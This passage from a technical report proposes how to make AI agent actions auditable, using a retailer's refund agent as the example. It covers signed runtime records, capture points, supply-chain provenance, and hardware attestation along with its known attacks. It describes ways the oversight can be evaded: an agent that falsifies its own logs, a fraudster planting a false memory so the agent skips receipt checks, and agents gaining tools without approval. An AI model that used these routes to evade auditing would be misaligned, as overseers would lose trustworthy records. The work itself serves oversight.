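Chueayen's verifiers must reject any record with an unknown field at the top level. This keeps independent verifiers simple and stops the format's meaning from drifting, but it also prevents the retailer from adding a field for its refund limit. The retailer would have to put the figure in a policy identifier or wait for a new version. Fields are just as hard to remove. Every version 1 record must include an estimate in euros of the cost that the system prevented, although the draft advises new issuers to enter zero and forbids verifiers to treat the number as proof of anything.

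Birkholz and colleagues, by contrast, allow extra fields almost everywhere. This lets a vendor's software keep its native data when it converts a conversation to the common format. But if one retailer writes "limit" and another writes "max_refund", the insurer's software will verify both signatures but may not be able to interpret either figure. Birkholz and colleagues also warn in the draft that unknown fields may not be safe to process or display.

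A workable compromise is a closed core with one signed area for extensions, where each extension's name starts with its owner's web domain. Emirdag already uses such prefixes for new types of action. The issuer should also be able to mark an extension as critical, so that a verifier that doesn't understand it rejects the record. COSE has a similar marker for its own headers. The retailer would mark a field as critical if the record would be misleading without it, such as "this amount is an estimate".

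### Where to capture the event

Emirdag leaves the capture method open, so two retailers could both conform and record very different shares of what their agents do.

| Capture point | What it sees | How a refund can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | Prompts, replies, tool requests, errors | The agent starts another program that the framework doesn't watch |
| Tool-call proxy | Every request and reply that passes through it | Software with a copy of the payment key calls the payment company directly |
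| Model provider's server | The prompt and the model's request for a refund | The retailer uses another model, or ordinary code issues the refund |
| Payment company | Every refund on the retailer's account with that company | The retailer pays through another company or gives store credit |

Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* describes these blind spots from experience with AgentTrace, Khare's open-source recorder for coding agents. A hook in the agent's host program receives only the events the host sends, and it may start after the session has begun. A proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, captures only the MCP traffic that goes through it.

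An agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, so the format by Birkholz and colleagues names the recording tool separately from the agent. The name helps a relying party ask the right questions, but it doesn't prove that the tool was independent of the agent.

For the refund agent, a tool-call proxy is probably the best capture point that the retailer can run. If only the proxy holds the payment key, the agent has to go through it to reach the payment company. The proxy can also run the limit check and record the result, which the payment company never sees. The insurer can compare the proxy's records with the payment company's list of refunds. A framework hook is worth adding to record the conversation, but the insurer should not rely on it for a complete record.

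A capture point also needs a rule for when recording fails. Microsoft's specification requires that recording never hold up a decision. Its event processor queues up to 1,024 events by default and discards the oldest when the queue is full. After five failed exports in a row, it stops trying for 60 seconds. This is sensible for performance monitoring, where losing an event does little harm. For refunds, it means that the $480 record could be lost by accident on a busy day, or that a dishonest employee could flood the queue to get rid of it. A payment proxy should refuse the refund if it can't save the record first.

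### Stating what the records cover

No capture point sees everything, so the records should include a statement of what they were meant to see. The retailer could sign one for each month and put its hash in every record. For March it might read:

- **Scope:** all refunds that the agent requests through proxy P, from 1 to 31 March.
- **Excluded:** refunds that staff issue by hand, and store credit.
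- **Access:** only proxy P holds the agent's payment key.
- **If recording fails:** the proxy refuses the refund.
- **Count:** 84,210 requests, 84,210 records, none dropped.

The count has to come in a closing statement at the end of the month, but the rest should be fixed at the start so that the retailer can't narrow the scope after a bad week.

Individual facts need labels too. Khare suggests marking each important fact as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown. In the refund's record, the amount would be "observed" because the proxy handled the request. The claim that the customer received the money would be "inferred" until the bank confirmed it. AgentTrace does not yet have a single measure of how complete a session's evidence is, so these labels remain a proposal.

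A coverage statement is still the retailer's own claim, but it is useful because others can show when it is wrong. If the payment company lists 84,211 refunds by the agent in March, one more than the retailer reported, the retailer has to explain the difference and can no longer say that the refund was outside the system's scope.

### When several companies' agents take part

Suppose the retailer's agent passes the refund to an agent at a payments contractor, which then instructs the bank. The retailer can record what it sent and what came back, but not what the contractor's agent did in between.

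*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has each party record its own part of the task. The retailer's agent attaches an "audit context" to its request, containing an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, and the chain of parties that have passed on authority. The contractor copies the task identifier into its own records and passes the context on to the bank. An auditor can later collect the three sets of records and put them in order. The receiving service records the request as it arrived at its boundary, not as the agent describes it, so if the retailer's agent reports a request for $480 and the contractor received one for $840, the auditor will find the difference.

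The shared identifier only helps sort records, because any party can copy it into an invented one. The sender and receiver can link their records more strongly by each computing and signing a digest of the request. The delegated authority needs a separate check. Munoz's profile lets a verifier determine whether the authority an agent passed on was equal to or narrower than its own, so a retailer's agent with a $500 limit could not validly authorise the contractor's agent to refund $900.

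The scheme fails when one company keeps no records. If the contractor drops the audit context, the bank's record of the $480 payment starts a new trail with no link to the retailer's request. The auditor can still match the two by amount and time, but can't tell whether the contractor's agent checked anything or changed the payee. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record. Companies that are willing to record may still use incompatible logins. The draft builds its chain of authority on OAuth, a standard for delegated access. In a reply on an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on steps that use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead.

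The IETF has no working group for this problem yet. Kühlewind and colleagues proposed one in May 2026 to define common record models and a way to pass the context along, but the IETF declined the request for a session on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September. In the meantime, the retailer's best protection is a contract that requires the contractor to return a signed record with every result. The retailer can then have its proxy treat a result without one as a failure.

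### What OpenTelemetry already provides

Many retailers will already collect some of these fields through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed account of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that replied, the number of tokens used, and the identifier and arguments of a tool call. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions for MCP and for the results of evaluations. A retailer that adopts these names can use the same trace identifier in its monitoring system and its signed records, and Emirdag's format has an optional field for that identifier.

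OpenTelemetry designed the conventions for engineers who trust their own systems. They specify no signature or link to the previous span, and the agent conventions published in April 2026 have no fields for the principal, the policy version or a human approval. Prompts and replies are not recorded by default. The software sets the provider's name to its "best knowledge", so the actual provider may differ. OpenTelemetry also allows sampling, in which a system keeps only some spans to save money. A sample can help engineers find out why refunds are slow, but it can't show that no refunds are missing from the record.

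The field names are not yet stable. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, which still had no official release by 21 August. A signed record, unlike a dashboard, cannot be updated when a field name changes. The retailer should therefore state the version of the conventions in each record, and sign the record at the proxy before the data enters a monitoring pipeline that may filter or rewrite it.

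## Identify the model and code with software supply-chain standards

The refund's record names a model and a policy version, and it comes from a proxy program that checked the limit. So far, the insurer must rely on the retailer to say what those names refer to. The retailer could later produce any file and call it "Version 12". Software engineers have a well-tested way to tie a name to exact bytes and their publisher, and much of it also works for the parts of an AI system that are files.

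A hash can show a programmer that a file arrived unaltered, but not who made it. In March 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of litellm, a library for calling language models, to PyPI, the public Python package index. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* explains that the uploads had valid hashes but had not come from the project's release process. A programmer can check a file's origin with *provenance*, signed information on where a piece of software came from and how it was built.

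### What an in-toto statement contains

in-toto is an open framework for signed claims about software. It calls these claims "attestations", which adds a third meaning to an overloaded word, so they are "signed statements" here. in-toto divides the format into four layers. The predicate holds the claim, the statement ties it to particular files, the envelope carries the signature, and a bundle groups several claims together.

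Suppose the retailer publishes version 12 of its refund policy as a file. The statement has four fields, defined in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*:

| Field | Purpose | Value for the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | Gives the version of the statement format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| `subject` | Lists the files, each with a digest and an optional name | refund-policy-12.json, with its SHA-256 digest |
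| `predicateType` | Identifies the kind of claim | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| `predicate` | Makes the claim | The retailer's release workflow produced this file from a particular commit (a saved state of the source code) |

Verifiers match the subject by digest only. If the retailer shows the insurer a different file under the same name, the statement doesn't apply to it. However, a subject can have several digests, and one match is enough. If a statement listed both SHA-256 and MD5, a careless verifier might accept a match on MD5 alone, even though attackers can create different files with the same MD5 digest. The insurer should therefore decide in advance which algorithms it accepts.

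in-toto also requires verifiers to ignore fields they don't recognise, unless a specification says otherwise. This is the opposite of Chueayen's rule for runtime records, but it suits build information, where an extra field rarely changes the meaning of the rest.

The envelope does not require the statement to be in a canonical form. According to PyPI, the signature covers the content's type and length and the exact bytes of the statement, and the envelope carries those same bytes.

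### SLSA's build levels

An in-toto statement can carry any claim, including a worthless one. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it would be to forge a claim about a build. In the current version, 1.2, SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though possibly incomplete or unsigned | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge it |
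| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Exposes tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build very hard |

None of these levels protects the insurer from a retailer that writes a bad program. If the source code allows refunds of $5,000, a Level 3 platform will still build it and issue valid provenance. The levels become useful once the insurer has reviewed the source code, because the provenance then links the program file to the commit that the insurer read.

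The refund policy is a text file that needs hardly any building, so how it was built matters less than who changed the limit and who approved the change. SLSA version 1.2 added a Source track for such questions. According to SLSA, Level 2 of this track concentrates on the history of changes, and Level 3 on continuous enforcement of technical controls. For policies and prompts, the Source track is probably more useful than the better-known build levels.

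### Sigstore's short-lived certificates and public log

Signed provenance needs a key, and keys that last for years get lost or stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces them with keys that a program uses once. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* describe the steps, which look like this when a workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub publishes a file:

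1. GitHub gives the workflow a token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
2. The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, enters a certificate for that identity and key in a public log, and issues it.
4. The workflow signs the statement and can throw the private key away.
5. The workflow sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns proof that it has entered them.

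PyPI's documentation takes apart a real example from November 2024. The certificate was valid for ten minutes, from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07, and Rekor recorded the signature at 22:37:08. The log held 25,232,885 entries at that point, and the proof of inclusion took twelve hashes. (A log of that size usually needs about 25, but this entry was the third from the end.)

To verify the file, a downloader checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio and names the expected publisher, that the signature is valid, and that the digest matches the file. The downloader also needs a reliable record of when the file was signed, because the certificate was valid for only ten minutes and the signature must have been made within that period. The first version of Rekor supplied the time from its own clock. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, this time was not part of the tamper-evident log, so Rekor's operator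 could change it without detection. In Rekor v2, released in October 2025, the time comes from a separate timestamp authority.

Sigstore shows that someone logged in as a given identity when signing, but not that this person was entitled to use the account. A thief who takes over the retailer's GitHub account can also get valid certificates. Those certificates would appear in the logs, so the retailer should monitor both logs for its own name.

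Sigstore is better suited to recording a policy file that changes once a month than a stream of refunds. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says the new log takes a few seconds to respond because it handles entries in batches. The log no longer stores the signed statements, so the retailer has to keep them and their proofs. It has also dropped the entry type for COSE, the signature format that Emirdag and Toraman use for runtime records.

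### What the TRACE package page proves

The PyPI page for the Python library of TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested records, is a good test of these tools. Version 0.1.1 appeared there shortly before TRACE's launch in June 2026. The page lists two files, each with an in-toto statement and a Sigstore log entry.

| Entry on the page | What a downloader can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
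| SHA-256 digest | A copy with this digest is the file that the statement covers | Whether the file is safe |
| Workflow `publish.yml` in `agentrust-io/trace-spec` | The signer held a token for that workflow, not just an upload password | Who can change or start the workflow |
| Commit `ae152e8b…`, tag v0.1.1 | The workflow ran on this state of the repository | Whether the file contains that code and nothing else |
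| Log entries 1803839626 and 1803839675 | Sigstore's public log holds both signatures | Whether anyone monitors the log |
| Statement type "publish" | The publisher meant to release this file | How the workflow built it |
| Access "private" | Outsiders could not read the repository at the time | What the source code was |

The TRACE page lists only a publish statement. PyPI requires this type of statement to have an empty predicate, because the certificate already identifies the publisher. PyPI also accepts SLSA provenance, which traces a file back to its source, but the page lists none. GitHub hosted the machine that ran the workflow, but that alone does not meet SLSA's Level 2, which also requires the platform to sign an account of the build.

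The private repository weakens the evidence further. In a discussion of whether PyPI should accept statements from private repositories, a developer called woodruffw pointed out that third parties can't really analyse those statements beyond a basic check that "GitHub promises this is right". A commit's identifier is a hash of the repository's contents, so if the project later opens the repository, anyone can fetch the named commit and compare it with the package.

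None of this makes the library suspect. A downloader has good evidence of where the file came from, and could notice if the next release came from another repository or had no statement. Snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that this would have exposed the litellm uploads if the project had been using signed statements. But Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* reports that Ultralytics, another Python project, already had valid statements when attackers compromised it, and that they mainly helped responders work out what had happened.

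The TRACE page has a more basic shortcoming for the insurer, because even complete provenance for the library would not show that the retailer had installed it, left it unmodified or configured it with a $500 limit.

### Models, prompts and tools as files

A model that the retailer has downloaded is a set of very large files, so the same method works. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format for models that the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. One signature can therefore cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) and datasets. This is better than signing only the weights, because a changed tokenizer or configuration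 can alter the model's answers even when the weights stay the same.

The signature is an in-toto statement in a Sigstore bundle. The signer can use Sigstore's short-lived keys, a company certificate or a bare key. A bare key is the weakest choice for the insurer because it doesn't link the signature to a named publisher. A model signature also doesn't describe how the model was trained. *Signing ML artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, lists signed provenance as a future goal of the OpenSSF tool.

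An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of what went into a model or application. *OMS model signature and other attestations* lists the typical contents as components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as inventories of ordinary software and later added fields for models and data. TRACE refers to SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.7 for its model inventory.

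Either format can be placed inside an in-toto statement, which shows who issued the inventory and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the inventory is complete, because a supplier can leave out an embarrassing dataset and sign the shorter version. The inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If a library in the refund proxy turns out to have a flaw, the retailer can use the inventory to find every version of the proxy that contained it, then use the runtime records to find every refund those versions handled.

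Prompts, tool definitions and policies are smaller and easier to hash, but teams often edit them in a web console that has no release process. The retailer should save each version as a file and sign it like code. The model reads the text of tool definitions, so changing a refund tool's description from "use after checking the order" to "use when a customer is unhappy" could change how often the agent issues refunds, even if no code changes.

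### Binding an agent to its tools

Agents can also acquire new tools while they run. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that an agent's login usually stays valid when this happens, so an agent approved to read orders might gain a payment tool without anyone approving the change.

Zhou's remedy is a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a single hash of its whole toolset. To compute the hash, the software lists each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions, puts the list into canonical form and applies SHA-256. A new customer message does not change the hash. Before releasing a credential, such as the retailer's payment key, a gateway computes the hash again from the agent's current tools. If the two hashes differ, the gateway withholds the credential, and a person or organisation has to approve a new certificate.

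The checks add little delay. On a laptop, Zhou's prototype hashed a list of ten tools in about 5 microseconds. All the checks together, including a signed log entry, added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a test with five cooperating agents and real calls to Claude, the checks added roughly 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

The prototype detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. In one attack, a tool kept its name and version while its code changed. In another, an agent certified for Claude Sonnet 4 used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhou designed the attacks around the properties that the system checks, so the results show that the mechanism works as intended but don't establish that it would stop an inventive attacker.

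Two limitations matter for the refund. The payment tool belongs to an outside company, and for closed tools like this Zhou hashes only the public description (name, version and interface), so the company could change the underlying code without changing the hash. More seriously, Zhou assumes that the organisations in the system are honest. The insurer can't assume that about the retailer, which could run the gateway itself and give it last month's list of tools. Zhou's design therefore protects well against an agent that drifts or is compromised by an attacker, but only weakly against a dishonest operator.

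### Where the build analogy fails

Much of SLSA's strength comes from separating the developer, who writes the code, from the platform that builds it and signs the provenance. The platform gains nothing by lying about a particular file. At runtime, the retailer usually fills both roles. It wrote the refund policy, and its own proxy signs the record of how the agent applied it. This is closer to a developer building a program on a personal laptop and then vouching for it, which SLSA would place no higher than Level 1.

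A build also happens once and yields a fixed file, which anyone can hash again years later. The refund agent's context differs for every customer and grows with each message and tool result, and the agent may keep a memory between conversations. Suppose a fraudster persuades the agent in April to remember that "this customer never needs to show a receipt". In May the agent refunds a camera that the customer never bought. The model, prompt, tools and policy match their signed versions, so every provenance check passes. Zhou's hash would not change either, because it deliberately leaves out memories. Each refund record therefore needs digests of both the conversation and the agent's memory.

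If the retailer uses a model hosted by a provider, it never holds the weights and can't hash them. TRACE's sample record nevertheless contains a weights digest for a hosted Claude model. The values are only illustrative, but an implementer who copied the sample would need a digest from Anthropic and would have no file to check it against. The digest proves nothing unless the provider signs it, and even a signed digest shows only which weights the provider says it used.

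The name of a hosted model is even weaker evidence of which model ran. Providers often offer a general name that points to the latest version, so the same name can refer to different models in March and June. A dated name is better, but it still relies on the provider's promise not to change the model behind it. IETF's *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN* (2026), an early draft, lists the case where someone alters a model's weights and leaves its identifier unchanged. Another draft, by Sharif, warns that providers may silently substitute less capable models. It proposes that providers sign each output together with information about the model that produced it, which the retailer can't do for them.

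With ordinary software, a sceptic can sometimes rebuild a program from source and check whether the result is identical. Reproducing a model's answer is much less reliable. Zhou sent each of 100 prompts ten times to nine models, with deliberate randomness turned off, and compared each model's answers to the same prompt character by character. On average, 98.7% of positions matched for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5, compared with 11.4% for answers from different models. A repeated answer could therefore be useful evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5, but a single one would be very weak evidence about Kimi K2.5.

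### What the refund record should refer to

The retailer can put everything that changes only at a release into one *release manifest*, a signed list of files and their digests. It can then register the manifest's signature with Sigstore and include the manifest's digest in every refund record. It should put anything that can change between refunds in the record itself.

| Item | Where it belongs | What the refund's record or manifest should give |
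|---|---|---|
| Proxy program | Manifest | Digest of the program file and of its SLSA provenance |
| Refund policy | Manifest | Digest of version 12, which contains the $500 limit |
| System prompt | Manifest | Digest of the full text |
| Tool definitions | Manifest, or the record if the agent can add tools | Digest of the complete list, including descriptions |
| Bill of materials | Manifest | Digest of the SPDX or CycloneDX file |
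| Downloaded model | Manifest | Digest of the signed model manifest |
| Hosted model | Record | Name requested, version in the provider's reply, and the provider's request number |
| Conversation and memory | Record | Digest of each when the agent called the refund tool |

For the program, the digest of the provenance is more useful than a field such as "SLSA level 2", which TRACE's sample record also includes. The level is someone's assessment of the build. With the digest, the insurer can ask for the provenance and make its own assessment.

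If the model is hosted, the record should mark the weights digest as unavailable. An empty field could mean the retailer forgot to fill it in, and a digest copied from elsewhere would look like evidence. The insurer can still use the provider's request number to ask the provider about the request.

Registering the manifest also helps with the insurer's original worry. If Sigstore logged the manifest in February, the retailer can't write a $500 policy after the March refund and pass it off as version 12, because the new file's digest would not match. The public log would show when the retailer publishes releases and possibly its repository's name, but not the policy itself. The retailer must keep every file in the manifest for as long as a claim could arise.

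## Prove that the named model and policy ran

A refund record can now point to version 12 of the policy, a particular build of the proxy program, and a signed model. But the retailer can still register all three, run a laxer proxy with no refund limit, and put a valid signature on the false statement "model M ran under policy P".

Better evidence can come from a processor that signs a record of the code it loaded, an auditor who reruns the same request, or a mathematical proof of the computation. How well each works depends on whether the insurer wants to verify the policy or the model. The limit check is a few lines of code that always give the same result for the same input. The model may fill hundreds of gigabytes, belong to another company, and produce different output when the same request is repeated.

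### Hardware attestation step by step

Suppose the retailer runs its refund proxy in a *confidential virtual machine*, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine from the software of the computer hosting it. In the terms of IETF's RATS architecture, an attestation would go like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
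2. A verifier acting for the insurer sends the proxy a *nonce*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce, the firmware version and whether debugging is on. RATS calls this the *evidence*.
4. The verifier traces the signature to the chip maker's certificate, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with *reference values*, the hashes it expects.
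5. The verifier signs an *attestation result*, and the insurer applies its own rules to decide whether to believe the proxy.

The fourth step depends on who supplies the reference values. If the retailer does, the hash of a proxy with no limit check will still match. The insurer needs the hash from someone who has read the source code and can link that code to the program file. SLSA provenance is designed to record this link.

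RATS allows the verifier's result to reach the relying party in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. The passport model suits the refund better because the insurer may not ask for the result until months later. The retailer should also keep the evidence so the insurer can have a second verifier appraise it.

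A nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose that number. It dates the signature only roughly, and the IETF warns that the values in a report may be much older than the signature. Timestamps from inside the TEE are no better in many systems, because the only clock is outside the protected area, where the host can change it. A third option is an *epoch ID*, a value that a trusted distributor sends to everybody at intervals, so the verifier doesn't have to track a separate nonce for every machine.

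Chip makers all have their own report formats. RFC 9711, published by the IETF in 2025, defines a common one, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). An EAT is a signed set of claims in JSON or CBOR. Its claims include `eat_nonce` for the freshness value, `dbgstat` for the debugging status, `measurements` for the hashes, and `submods` for the claims of separate components such as a graphics chip. Nearly all the claims are optional, so two valid tokens may have little in common. A standard for runtime records should therefore specify an EAT *profile*, which lists the claims a token must contain and defines how to encode them.

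### Tie the signing key to the program

The report describes the proxy at start-up, but the refund may come hours later. A signing key connects the two. After starting, the proxy creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts the hash of the public key into a field of the report before the hardware signs it. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, calls such a key "attestation-bound".

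The insurer can then trace the refund record back to the reviewed program. The record's signature matches a public key, the report contains that key's hash, and the report's measurement matches the program. One report can support thousands of records. When the proxy restarts, it needs a new key and a new report.

This improves on a hardware security module, which will sign any false record the capture program sends it. Here only the reviewed program can use the key, so the reviewer can check that the program signs "allowed" only after comparing the amount with the limit. The reviewer must also check that the program never exports the key or signs text supplied from outside.

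The measurement may not cover files that the proxy loads later, such as the refund policy. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping an AI system's guardrail rules in separate configuration files and hashing them as they load. The retailer's proxy would hash version 12 of the policy and write the digest into every record.

Even then, the retailer could run the attested proxy but issue refunds through another program. The retailer can prevent this by having a key server release the payment key only to a machine that has passed attestation. Spina and colleagues list controlling access to keys as one use of an attestation verdict.

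### Adding the graphics processor

If the retailer hosts its own model, most of the computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's report doesn't cover. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a protected mode and sign their own attestation reports. The verifier has to check both reports and make sure they come from the same computer.

Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be derived from the same inputs as the main processor's, such as the verifier's challenge and the hash of the connection's public key, so that the verifier can calculate what the GPU's nonce should be. In a server with eight GPUs, each GPU needs its own report, and if any report fails verification, the whole server fails. The draft offers this part as guidance because vendors' designs are still changing.

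A report on the code doesn't identify the weights. Spina and colleagues note that hashing the weights at every start would take too long, because the files can exceed 100 gigabytes. They propose storing the weights under *authenticated encryption*, in which decryption fails if anyone has changed the file. A key server would release the decryption key only after attestation. But anyone who holds the encryption key can encrypt a different model, and it will decrypt without error. If the retailer could hold that key, the record also needs the digest of the weights, as the draft recommends.

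The two reports may require trust in different parties. The draft distinguishes certificates that lead directly to the chip maker, tokens from a cloud company's checking service, and tokens from an online service that the chip maker runs. A machine might use a certificate for its processor and a token from the chip maker's service for its GPU. The insurer would then have to trust the GPU maker to run that service honestly when it issues the token, as well as trust the maker's chips.

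Outsiders have had trouble checking Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from fragmented information, and only one component, a driver module, was open source. A later study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that the system encrypts the content of commands sent to the GPU but not the data that organises the command queue. The study calls the protected mode a major step forward but says the proprietary parts still make analysis difficult.

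### Attacks since 2025

Attestation can be trusted only as far as the chip protects its keys and memory. Researchers have broken the main server TEEs several times since 2025, and most of the attacks could let an attacker forge the attestation evidence.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result for the refund in *DDRop*. They launched a rogue virtual machine on an Intel server and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. The machine then passed attestation. A dishonest retailer would want to do the same, giving a lax proxy the reviewed proxy's measurement. Intel's stronger memory-protection mode did not prevent the attack. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on fully patched Intel TDX machines could only expose data, and DDRop was the first that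 could also tamper with it.

A year earlier, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, had extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign any report they liked. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's attestation while running an unprotected workload. A shared nonce would probably not have stopped them, because someone who can forge the processor's report can pass the right nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere.

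Two attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first server chips with SEV-SNP. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the newest firmware does not protect a verifier. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP, in which malicious host software can forge valid reports and read or change protected memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, an attack that exposes data on the same technology.

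The table also includes two physical attacks from autumn 2025: Battering RAM, which KU Leuven announced, and WireTap, which The Hacker News (2025) reported.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap, 2025 | Direct access to the hardware | About $1,000 | Memory secrecy and attestation keys of Intel SGX |
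| TEE.fail, 2025 | Direct access, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside AMD virtual machines |
| Milan root secret, 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | Attestation on first-generation AMD SEV-SNP chips |
| DDRop, 2026 | One brief visit, plus control of the host | $159 in parts | Measurements on Intel TDX, and protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD |
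| Mior, 2026 | Control of the host's software | None | Protected memory and attestation reports on AMD SEV-SNP |

The chip makers say their products were never meant to stop the 2025 physical attacks. Intel (2025) said WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection it offers and did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities, though it said a stronger mode on newer chips helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the third attack. AMD likewise said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. For the software attack on Milan, however, AMD acknowledged the flaw behind the first stage and issued a security bulletin, according to Shen and Qin.

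A quick fix is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update to existing chips can change how they encrypt memory. The chips' designers gave up some protection to cover far more memory, increasing the amount from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

### When the operator owns the machine

The vendors' exclusion makes sense for a company that rents a protected machine in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers and other tenants, but not for an operator that wants to prove its honesty with its own hardware. If the retailer owns the server, it has unlimited time alone with the machine, full control of the host's software, and a reason to cheat. The $159 cost of parts would not deter it when the insurance covers a million refunds a year.

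An attestation from a machine in the retailer's own building is therefore weak evidence that the retailer didn't tamper with it. It still helps against outside intruders, and against employees who can't enter the server room or control the host. A standard should require the record to include who physically controls the hardware. Intel tells relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

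The retailer can improve its evidence by renting the machine from a cloud company. It then controls neither the hardware nor the host's software, which rules out all six attacks unless someone at the cloud company helps. The insurer also has to know that the report came from the cloud company's machine, because an ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple way to show which organisation manages the machine that produced an attestation report. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the report or in the chip maker's certificate for the processor. The organisation signs its own certificate over that identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifiers match. If an attacker combines a cloud company's certificate with a report from a machine at home, they will differ. In tests on Intel TDX, the method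 added about 5 milliseconds to verification. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but Sakurai points out that each covers only that company's own chips, and that AMD's is meant for cloud providers. TEE Anchor assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the certified organisation's machines. If the retailer certifies its own servers, the certificate proves that the party the insurer distrusts holds them. The insurer should therefore choose which organisations' certificates it accepts.

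A related weakness affects live connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on *attested TLS*, which adds attestation to an ordinary encrypted connection. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. With all seven, a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one. This matters more to a customer who sends card details because the server looked trustworthy than to an insurer checking a stored refund record, since the insurer relies on the record's signature regardless of the connection that delivered it.

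New attacks also weaken old evidence. If a method of forging reports becomes public in September, the retailer could use it in October to create a report dated March. To prevent this, the retailer should have an outside party timestamp each report on the day it arrives.

### Changes after start-up

The start-up measurement would stay the same if an intruder later loaded new code into the running virtual machine or tampered with its operating system. Spina and colleagues therefore propose repeating the checks for as long as the system runs. Their framework, written with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, was at version 0.9.6 and open for public comment in May 2026.

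It sorts evidence into three layers. The first covers the hardware and firmware, including any GPUs. The second covers the software and files that the machine loaded, including the signed model and the guardrail settings. The third covers changes to the core of the operating system, newly started programs, and outgoing network connections while the system is running. For the refund proxy, a connection to an unknown server or a newly opened command shell would count as a deviation.

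The draft recommends checking the third layer every 60 seconds by default. Each check returns a pass, an alert or a failure, and a failure cancels every earlier assurance about the machine. If the machine stops reporting for twice the interval, the system treats that as a failure. The retailer's agent made 84,210 refund requests in March, or about two a minute, so with the default settings roughly four refunds could go out after a machine stops reporting and before the system treats it as failed. That seems acceptable at $500 each. A proxy that approves million-dollar payments would need a fresh check before each one, which the draft allows by providing for checks on demand.

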